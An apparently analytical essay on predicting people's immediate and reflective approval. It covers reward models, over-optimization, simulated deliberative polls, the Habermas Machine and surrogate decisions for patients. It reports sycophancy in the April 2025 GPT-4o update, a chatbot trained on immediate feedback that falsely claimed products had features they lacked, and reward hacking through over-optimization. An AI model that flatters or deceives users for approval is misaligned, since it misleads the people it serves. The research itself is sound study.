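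Wang and colleagues built a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each answer. The scores formed separate clusters for 38 percent of answers that people rated similarly for helpfulness, and for 63 percent of those that received both low and high ratings. The range also indicated how uncertain the model was. Setting aside the 30 percent of comparisons on which it was least certain raised its accuracy from 81 to 88 percent for helpfulness and from 74 to 79 percent for harmlessness. An assistant could use such a measure to decide when to ask, and it looks more dependable than the confidence GPT-5 reported in its moral ratings.

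### How accurate reward models are

Predicting which of two answers a person will prefer has proved difficult. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced the PPE benchmark, part of which tests reward models on people's preferences between chatbot answers. Wang and colleagues report accuracies on that part of 52 to 71 percent for 21 models, where guessing would give 50. The best model belongs to a series described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose developers assembled 26 million curated comparisons. GPT-4o, a general model used as a judge, reached 68 percent.

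*DualEval* (2026) reports higher figures for a proprietary reward model, which picked the human favorite in 72 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the subject. A public model did so in 57 to 71 percent. The researchers left out ties, which makes the task easier. Both models did best on mathematics, where people presumably tend to prefer the correct answer, so a model can predict their choice by working out which answer is correct.

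The highest published scores come from tests that focus less on preference. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that the best reward models score about 85 percent on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a model picks the answer that is correct, safe or faithful to the instructions. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues collected new requests from people instead of reusing those in existing tests, and models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The unfamiliar requests explain only part of that drop, because the researchers also designed the new test to be harder.

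Reward models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Wang and colleagues cite about 63 percent agreement between raters in a well-known Anthropic dataset. People also change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same answer 68 percent of the time.

A model can predict individual choices more often than two people agree with each other, for the same reason that normalized accuracy can exceed 1. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) nevertheless treats agreement as a ceiling. Experts who compared research reports agreed on 71.4 percent of pairs, the model was right on 65.7 percent of new pairs, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But if 82.7 percent of experts preferred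 the more popular report in every pair, two experts would agree about 71.4 percent of the time, while a model that always picked the more popular report would be right about 82.7 percent of individual choices. The ceiling is as low as 71.4 percent only if experts are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. It is probably somewhere between these two figures, so the model may have had considerably more room to improve than the paper suggests.

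Agreement can also change when raters have to explain themselves. Three raters with PhDs who ranked research reports for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) agreed 63 percent of the time at first and about 85 percent after discussion. They were trying to reach a consensus, so agreement was likely to rise whether or not they were persuaded. Still, they must have changed many of their rankings, and a model that had learned only the original rankings would have gotten the changed ones wrong.

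Reward models do worse where opinion is divided. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores with people's on 500 items. For a large reward model built on Llama 3.1, the rank correlation was 0.25 on all items and 0.11 on the 65 percent on which people disagreed most.

### Selecting answers that score well

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail on the answers it is used to select. Suppose its only serious mistake is giving its highest scores to a type of empty flattery found in one answer in a thousand. About 0.2 percent of random pairs of answers would contain this flattery, so the mistake would barely lower the model's measured accuracy on an ordinary test. But an assistant that sends the highest-scoring of ten answers will send the flattery about 1 percent of the time, and one that chooses from a thousand answers will send it 63 percent of the time.

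Researchers call this over-optimization, and Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in a 2023 paper. They needed far more judgments than people could supply, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained other reward models on the stand-in's choices, used those models to select answers, and scored the selected answers with the stand-in. The stand-in's scores rose at first, then fell as selection got stronger, even though the trained models' scores kept rising.

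The curves had a simple form. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from what the assistant would normally write. When the assistant picks the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. The gain in quality according to the stand-in was roughly

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at d = α/β the selected answers are no better than unselected ones.

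An imperfect predictor doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model's scores were all too high by the same amount, it would still rank every answer correctly, so selecting on those scores would do no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors are concentrated in the answers that selection favors. The problem also occurs outside experiments with a stand-in. On questions with checkable answers, Wang and colleagues found that some reward models stopped choosing better answers, or chose worse ones, as the number of candidates grew, though their own did not.

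Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a simple model to derive a limit on how much additional comparisons can help. Comparing every pair among m answers takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, so M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) answers. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers is about σ√(2 ln m) better than average. The achievable gain therefore grows only with the square root of the logarithm of M.

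They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99 percent of the variation in peak quality, whereas a straight line explained 57 percent. If the formula continued to hold, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. With a plain logarithm, which fitted that model's results almost as well, the number would be 150 million. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less.

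Aouad and colleagues also added random errors to the stand-in's choices, changing about a third of them, and the growth followed much the same pattern. This is encouraging for anyone learning from inconsistent raters. It does not help if quick judgments err in a consistent direction, because more comparisons would then teach the model that error more thoroughly. The stand-in also has no considered judgments, so these experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the source of its training data, but not the further gap between people's quick and considered approval.

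The same problem arises whenever an assistant considers several actions and takes the one it predicts a person would approve of most. Its prediction for that action will tend to be too optimistic, and more so the more actions it considered. An assistant should therefore trust its prediction less after searching through a thousand options than after comparing a few.

### Approval now and approval later

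OpenAI encountered the difference between immediate and later approval in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. In tests before release, users seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Those who complained may never have clicked thumbs-up, so the case does not show the same people changing their minds. It also does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the company had changed several things at once.

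Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked the same people for their judgments twice. The researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see all the products' features. One chatbot learned from feedback given right after the conversation, and another from feedback given after the purchase, once the shopper knew whether the product met the requirement. Language models played the shoppers, predicted the outcomes and gave the feedback for both chatbots. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to exaggerate, and would claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not.

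The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. People rated the conversation from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the conversation again, and decided whether to keep the product. The researchers scored usefulness by what people chose: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that met it.

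| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings were nearly the same for the two chatbots, and for the first chatbot, they had no clear relationship to how useful the advice had been. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot.

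The experiment also gives some reason to think that later judgments can be predicted. The second chatbot learned entirely from a simulation of what shoppers would think later, with no human feedback during training, and real people were then more satisfied in hindsight. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes need not be very accurate, as long as they do not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, because then the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

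However, people lowered their ratings because they learned a fact, and almost anyone would be annoyed to find that a television lacked the feature they had asked for. It is harder to predict how someone will settle a conflict between two things they care about when no new fact will decide it. The experiment tests one part of considered judgment, having the relevant information, but not the weighing of opposing reasons.

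In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in real use of Anthropic's Claude. They classified conversations by whether the assistant might lead a user to false beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. Even the most common kind was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, moderate and severe cases of all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

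Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted on the assistant's judgments or words in a way that did not reflect their own values. Some had sent messages written by the assistant and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed.

These results are consistent with people later disapproving of help they liked at first, but they don't show how often this happens. The study compares different conversations rather than the same people at two times. The researchers also used expressions of regret as one sign for identifying the low-rated conversations, so the low ratings partly reflect how those conversations were selected. Users who rate conversations may also not be typical.

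A reward model need not copy every tendency in immediate ratings. Sharma and colleagues used one, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select from up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over from the user. Selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much, whereas the thumbs-up ratings would suggest an increase. But a good predictor of what people endorse on reflection would presumably have lowered that share where users would later regret the help.

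### Whether longer reasoning predicts longer thought

Many language models can now reason at length before answering. If reasoning changed a model's verdicts the way reflection changes people's, one could predict people's considered judgments by letting the model reason longer. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models' moral verdicts with their reasoning mode on and off, or at its lowest setting where it could not be turned off. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, and the comparison uses the majority verdict. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict. The table gives the average length of the reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

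| Model | Average reasoning, in tokens | Verdicts that changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed few of the models' verdicts, and some of these changes may have been chance, because the models' answers varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios even when the setup stayed the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 14 percent of people's ratings of sacrificial dilemmas switched sides within about a week, although no one had asked the participants to reflect. The scenarios and methods differ, but these results give no evidence that the models' reasoning reproduces even the ordinary changes in human opinion. Reasoning more often changed which theory the models named than which verdict they gave,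 so much of its effect was on how they labeled their reasons.

On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed in instant mode, reasoning brought them somewhat closer together, raising the average number of agreeing pairs from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur cautions that this result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. On the other 79 scenarios, where all five models had agreed, reasoning produced a dissenter in four. Even firm convergence among models would not show that people converge on the same verdicts, because the study collected no human answers and asked the models for their own verdicts, not for predictions of anyone else's. The reasoning was also short in some cases, with Claude's 33 tokens amounting to a sentence or two, so the results are little evidence of what long deliberation would do.

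Better reasoning could also make some predictions worse. Ryan Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that when several leading models were asked to predict or simulate people's choices between gambles, the predicted choices were more rational than the real ones and followed each gamble's average payoff more closely. Zhang and Ma's digital twins showed a similar tendency in the vaccine problem. A model that works out the best answer and then predicts that people will give it may make this mistake more often.

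As with the vaccine, such predictions might be right about people's considered judgments. The data from 2018 allow a rough check. Evans and colleagues calculated the error from always predicting that people would end up certain of the correct answer. It was 0.216 on estimation and 0.242 on fact-checking, much worse than the 0.138 and 0.137 from always answering 50 percent. Even with up to eight minutes and a search engine, people were often unsure or wrong. Longer thought might have brought them closer to the truth, but predictions based on the assumption that it always does would have to be tested against the judgments of people who had thought for longer.

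## Deliberative polls as a test of predicted reflection

To test predictions of what people would think after longer reflection, researchers need answers from people who have reflected for longer. Political scientists have collected such answers for decades. James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s, and the Stanford laboratory that grew out of his work has run more than 150 polls. In a deliberative poll, a random, representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses policy proposals in small groups with people who hold other views, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers a second survey (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, *DeliberationBench*, 2026).

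Deliberative polls aim to find out what a whole population would think if everyone had the time and resources to consider an issue in depth. The second survey, taken after deliberation, is the nearest thing to a record of a public's considered judgment, because participants have had time, relevant information and a chance to weigh opposing reasons. By contrast, participants in Evans and colleagues' experiment had at most eight minutes and no one to discuss the issue with. Some participants in deliberative polls also form a view where they had none. In a 2021 poll run with 38 American colleges and universities, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 14.0 to 3.2 percent (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, *Beyond Polarization*, 2026).

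### Doubts about the second survey

People's answers change between two surveys even if they don't deliberate. Goyal and colleagues examined two large online polls that Stanford ran with Meta, each with a control group that answered both surveys without deliberating. For every question they calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place in the order from least to most supportive, and about 0 if the second order is unrelated to the first. In the 2022 poll, which covered 32 countries, the median tau was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. The share of pairs of people who keep their order is (1 + tau)/2, which is about 62 percent for participants and 65 percent for the control group, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most of the reshuffling would apparently have happened without deliberation. One participant's second answer is therefore a noisy record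 of what she concluded. The average over several hundred participants is much steadier, so these polls are a better test of predictions about a public than about its individual members.

A person's conclusion may also depend on which discussion room she was in. For the 2021 poll, Goyal and colleagues had a language model code 6,232 statements as opposing, neutral or supportive (0, 1 or 2). Rooms whose average was one point higher ended up 1.6 points more favorable on the survey's 0–10 scale, after adjusting for their initial opinion. Among people who had said nothing on the topic, the difference was 1.2 points. These are correlations, and people who were already changing their minds may have spoken more favorably as a result. The association was stronger where speakers supported their statements with examples or anecdotes, but not where they introduced new ideas. This is consistent with people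 responding to reasons, though a vivid anecdote may not be a good reason.

Organizers also influence the result through the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues concede that somebody has to choose what goes into it, and a different but equally balanced selection might have led participants to different conclusions. Deliberation can also increase disagreement. In the 2022 poll, opinions became more spread out on 39 percent of the questions, compared with 3 percent in the control group. A model that predicted only the average opinion after deliberation would miss any such increase.

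### South Korea's nuclear poll

In 2017, a public committee in South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether the country should resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce the results with language models. They built 498 simulated respondents, or agents, from real records of the first survey, matching the panel on initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent was told a real person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. In the main experiment, it was not told that person's answer. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

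The table gives the percentage in favor of resuming, among those who chose a side. The real panel answered before receiving information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. In the last column, the agents spoke for three rounds without seeing what the others said.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After speaking alone |
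|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting, while the real panel favored resuming. The models' final errors ranged from 10 to 29 percentage points, and guessing an even split would have been closer than every model's prediction.

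The panel's own figures leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8 percent of the panel to 3.3 percent, and so show almost no change. As a share of everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 percent. Roughly a third of the panel made up their minds, and an assistant would need to predict this kind of judgment. When Jang and colleagues gave the agents the option of reserving judgment, the undecided share fell in every model, from between 11 and 67 percent at the start to between 0 and 27 percent after the debate. The agents thus became more decided, as people did, but did not reproduce which side people chose. The committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check the agents person by person.

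The agents did better at comparing groups. Where two groups in the real first survey differed by more than five points, the models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Their estimates for each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average. In a separate test on eight other policy questions, with simulated Koreans who had no party affiliation, no model got the direction right in more than half of 110 comparisons. Party information in the first test may account for much of the difference between the two results.

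The setup put the models at a disadvantage. They read summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, whereas the panel had study materials, expert presentations, question sessions and three days together. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning. After reading the summaries, agents from five of the six models moved toward halting, while the panel had moved slightly toward resuming after studying its own materials. No person read the summaries, so it's possible they would have moved people toward halting too.

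### What changed the agents' minds

The last column shows what Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue, in which each agent gets the same instructions and speaks as often as in a debate but sees only its own earlier statements. If the agents in the debates had changed their minds mainly because of what others said, the two conditions should have ended differently. But the final shares differed by at most 9 points, and in four of the six models the monologues came closer to the real panel.

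The same thing happened in debates on the other policy questions. Across the six models, 41 to 50 percent of agents changed sides when they debated and 39 to 44 percent when they spoke alone. GPT-6 Sol's groups also tended to end with nearly the same positions whether all six agents began on one side, all began on the other, or they were evenly split. Other agents' arguments had some influence, since individual groups differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the monologue, but the extra difference averaged well under one agent per group. None of this would be visible in the transcripts, because groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to others as groups in which many agents did.

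People also change their answers without hearing anyone else, as Goyal's control groups did, and the Korean panel had no monologue condition. Changing their minds privately therefore doesn't in itself make the agents unlike people. The more serious problem is that the group's starting opinions had so little effect on its final ones, which suggests that the outcome came mostly from the model's own bias on the question rather than from the people it was supposed to represent.

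A second test varied the supposed source of a statement. Jang and colleagues showed each agent a statement opposing its current position and presented it as the agent's own last statement, as an expert's, as another participant's, or with no source. When the statement was attributed to the agent itself, 93 percent of GPT-6 Sol agents switched sides, compared with 75 percent when it had no source, 34 percent when it was attributed to an expert and 18 percent when it was attributed to another participant. In every model, fewer agents switched when the statement was attributed to another participant than when it had no source.

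The figure for an agent's "own" statement is probably very high because the model is staying in character, not because the argument persuaded it. If the record shows that a character has just argued for halting, a model playing that character will tend to report that it favors halting. The low figure for other participants is harder to interpret because the researchers did not run the test on people, who might also trust an expert more than a stranger. But a simulation in which agents heavily discount one another is a poor way to predict the effects of a discussion.

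The poll was well known enough to have been in the models' training data. When asked directly, without playing a citizen, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming. To test whether this knowledge affected the simulation, Jang and colleagues repeated it with a fictional plant called Garam and removed the date and local place names. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away. GPT-6 Luna's final share for resuming dropped from 45.0 to 18.7 percent. So memory of the outcome does not explain the failure, and the real names may have helped some models. However, the summaries still contained identifying details, including a particular earthquake and the original costs.

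Telling the agents how their real counterparts had first answered brought their final shares closer to the panel's, to between 43 and 54 percent, mostly because the agents adopted those answers. Using the panel's first result as the prediction would have been off by only 2.2 points.

### Hostility toward the other party

The Korean test scored a single question, while *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used 72 from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll. It created a persona for each of the poll's 526 participants from 13 facts such as party, age, race and income. The models answered on a scale from 0 to 10, once without a briefing and once after reading one. Only GPT-5.1 was run with all the personas and questions. The other models were given 20 questions, and three of them were run with only 100 personas.

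The models differed most from people on five statements about "those people", a phrase Wali and Tayyab take to mean supporters of the other party. Participants' average answer fell by 0.21 points, which the researchers read as a decline in hostility. GPT-5.1's average rose by 0.50, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. The averages for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B fell by 1.04, 1.36 and 1.42, five to seven times as much as the participants'.

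These averages are hard to compare because one of the five statements, that the other side has good reasons, is favorable to that side. Agreeing with it means less hostility but is scored as more hostility in the published averages. The next table gives the change on each statement and the averages with that item reversed.

| Statement about "those people" | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
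| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe some things that aren't true | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons, but the other side has better ones | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They are looking out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Average as published | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average with the favorable statement reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

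With the item reversed, people's hostility fell about three times as much as the published figure, and Gemini's change was about twice as large as people's rather than more than six times as large. GPT-5.1's change was still in the wrong direction.

The comparison is also uneven, because America in One Room's participants met in person, talked in moderated small groups and heard competing experts, while the models mainly read a briefing and replied with a number. This difference matters especially for hostility. Someone who spends hours with political opponents may well come to think better of them, but there is no obvious reason why reading about tax and immigration policy would have that effect. A group of people who read only the briefing would have shown whether it does, but the poll did not include one. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge the difference and also tried adding written comments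 from other simulated participants. GPT-5.1's increase in hostility then shrank from 0.50 to 0.17, but Gemini's decrease became even more exaggerated.

Another variation replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini then each became 0.75 points less hostile. More than half of Gemini's original change could therefore occur without relevant information, much as Jang's agents changed sides without hearing each other. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction with the policy briefing, so the content clearly mattered for that model.

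Wali and Tayyab attribute this to the models relying on a stereotype of how partisans behave instead of working out how the information would affect them. Some of their results fit this explanation, such as GPT-5.1's personas becoming more hostile to the other party and less hostile to their own. But the vague wording of the questions may explain part of the pattern. The largest increase in hostility was among independents, who have no obvious opposing party. When the researchers left out independents and named the party, GPT-5.1's increase fell to 0.24, and Gemini's change was −0.34, close to the change among people.

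GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where it moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47 questions, compared with four of the five questions about the other party. Testing it on policy alone would not have revealed the failure on questions about the other party.

### When real people talk to a model

Hewitt and colleagues instead had people do the reflecting. They recruited 4,088 Americans, assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, and surveyed them before and after a conversation with the model. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic, and the rest talked about travel. The topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, and about half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave. They then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

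People's views tended to move in the same direction as those of the earlier participants. The association was statistically significant for the proposals about chatbots and for those about American politics, and there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, so a short conversation may give people some of what they gain from a deliberative poll.

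The conversations did not, however, make people less polarized. In the original polls, the spread of opinion shrank and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale. After the conversations, the spread was slightly larger, though the increase was not clearly greater than in the travel group, and the partisan gap was unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Participants also never met anyone from the other party, which may have mattered.

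This experiment measures the models' influence on people, not their ability to predict, because nobody asked a model what a participant or a public would conclude. A model could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by supplying accurate information, without being able to foresee the result. Even a model that could forecast the result perfectly might present only one side of an issue in conversation. Confusing influence with prediction is also dangerous in practice. If an assistant predicts that its user will favor some action on reflection and then talks her into it, her agreement is poor evidence that the prediction was right.

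### Writing new statements and asking people to judge them

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts individuals' preferences and then collects their actual preferences. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, designed it to write statements that a divided group could support. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements. A separate reward model used each participant's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and returned the winner.

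Participants then rated and ranked several winning statements, criticized the best one, and judged a new set written in response to their criticisms. The system generated all the statements, so they were new to both the model and the people judging them. The procedure is an unusually direct test of hypothetical endorsement, because the system writes statements based on a prediction of what people would approve, and those people then say whether they approve.

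Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants, not professionals, though the researchers trained them and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper on the system, the simulated election contributed more than any other part to how strongly people endorsed the results. The predictions must therefore have carried information about people's preferences. But participants never saw most of the losing candidates, and the main results measure how much people liked the winners, not how often the system ranked statements correctly for each person. The later paper also warns that such predictions may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English or have trouble expressing their views,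 a difference that average approval could hide.

The process itself might also have produced the approval. At the end of 67 percent of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion. Yet in 60 percent of rounds they reported that their view had not changed. So the statements often seem to have expressed people's existing views better than they had themselves, although people are not very good at noticing when their views have changed. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, but did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

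The participants' judgments fall between snap judgments and considered ones. Participants spent about 15 minutes on each question, read arguments from several sides and wrote down their objections. They heard no experts, and nobody checked the facts. Even when Tessler and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 200 people for a virtual citizens' assembly, they left out the evidence-gathering stage that such assemblies normally include.

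Sara Fish and colleagues proposed a related method, generative social choice, in 2023. It also uses a language model to write new statements and predict how much each person would agree with them. It selects a small set of statements so that every sufficiently large group with similar views has one that represents it, rather than looking for a single statement everyone can accept. The researchers then asked people how well the selected statements represented them. This method is useful to an assistant when people are divided, because the assistant does not have to predict that they will agree.

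### Why the results seem to disagree

The simulated polls went badly, whereas the conversations and the Habermas Machine went fairly well. Much of the difference comes from what the model had to do in each design. In Hewitt's experiment, the model supplied information and arguments, and real people decided what to make of them. Jang's agents had to supply the arguments and also react to them as a Korean public would, and they got the reactions wrong. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments for people to consider, although they had no record of the real panel's arguments to compare with the simulated ones.

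The models also had very different information about people. Jang's agents had five facts about each person, and Wali and Tayyab's had 13. Apart from party, none of these facts were about the person's views on the question. The Habermas Machine had a paragraph from each participant on the question itself. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that digital twins predict best when the person has already answered something similar. It also means the Habermas Machine provides only limited evidence about an assistant facing a case its user never considered, because the user will not have written a paragraph about it.

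The Habermas Machine also had an easier target. It only had to rank statements in the right order for each person, which a predictor can do perfectly even if it exaggerates every preference. The simulated polls had to get the size of a majority or of a change right.

Both simulations had models emulate people rather than estimate what share of a public would support a proposal after deliberating. The one exception was Jang's direct question about the Korean result, which tested memory. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, assistants were better at estimating than at emulating, so the failures of these agents do not show that a model couldn't forecast a deliberative poll. A fair test would need a poll held after the model's training, and the forecast would have to be more accurate than assuming that opinions don't change. In Korea, that assumption was more accurate than every simulation,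 including those given people's initial answers. On hostility toward the other party, with the favorable statement reverse-scored, it would have been off by 0.62 points, compared with 0.69 for Gemini and 1.15 for GPT-5.1.

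## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot be asked

When an unconscious patient needs treatment, doctors and relatives have to act on a guess about what the patient would have chosen. Unlike a forecast of a deliberative poll, this guess may never be checked against an actual result. They have relied on such hypothetical endorsements for decades, and researchers have measured how often the guesses are right.

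Under the usual standard, substituted judgment, the person who decides for the patient (the surrogate, usually a close relative) should make the choice the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she still had the capacity, and a moral claim, that it is right to act on the answer. When nobody knows what she would have wanted, the surrogate is traditionally expected to do what is best for her.

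### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' choices with surrogates' predictions. Patients imagined being too ill to decide and said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Their surrogates separately predicted the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

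Studies disagree about whether discussing a patient's preferences helps surrogates predict them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were significantly more accurate. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. According to *I Wish I Knew*, however, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. Many conversations may be too general to settle a particular case, as the life stories in Park and colleagues' interviews often were.

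Surrogates may also be guided by their own wishes. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 6,000 people judged what a surrogate should choose for an unconscious 85-year-old. People who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. Even when the patient had requested such treatment in writing, participants recommended it 18.6 percentage points less often if the patient had dementia. The patients were fictional strangers, so the study does not show how often real relatives put their own wishes first.

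Surrogates can agree with patients often without knowing them well, because nearly everyone may want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* compared the answers of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right about 96 percent of patients, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18. Predicting that everyone wanted the drug would have been right about 97.5 percent. In two other scenarios, predicting the most common answer would have beaten the surrogates by 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points.

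### From a simple rule to a personal model

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and does not want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 percent of the same cases. Both figures are higher than surrogates' overall accuracy of 68 percent, probably because the scenarios suitable for this comparison were easier.

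The rule and the relatives could have been equally accurate but wrong about different patients. The rule predicts the majority's wish for everyone, so it is wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. A relative might know that a patient would want this. In one national survey, 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in that state, which leaves a sizable minority.

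Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the data it would need. Large surveys would record people's age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion and other characteristics, along with their health, values, relevant experiences and choices in hypothetical medical scenarios. A statistical model would find which characteristics are associated with which choices. Doctors would then enter an incapacitated patient's characteristics and condition and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

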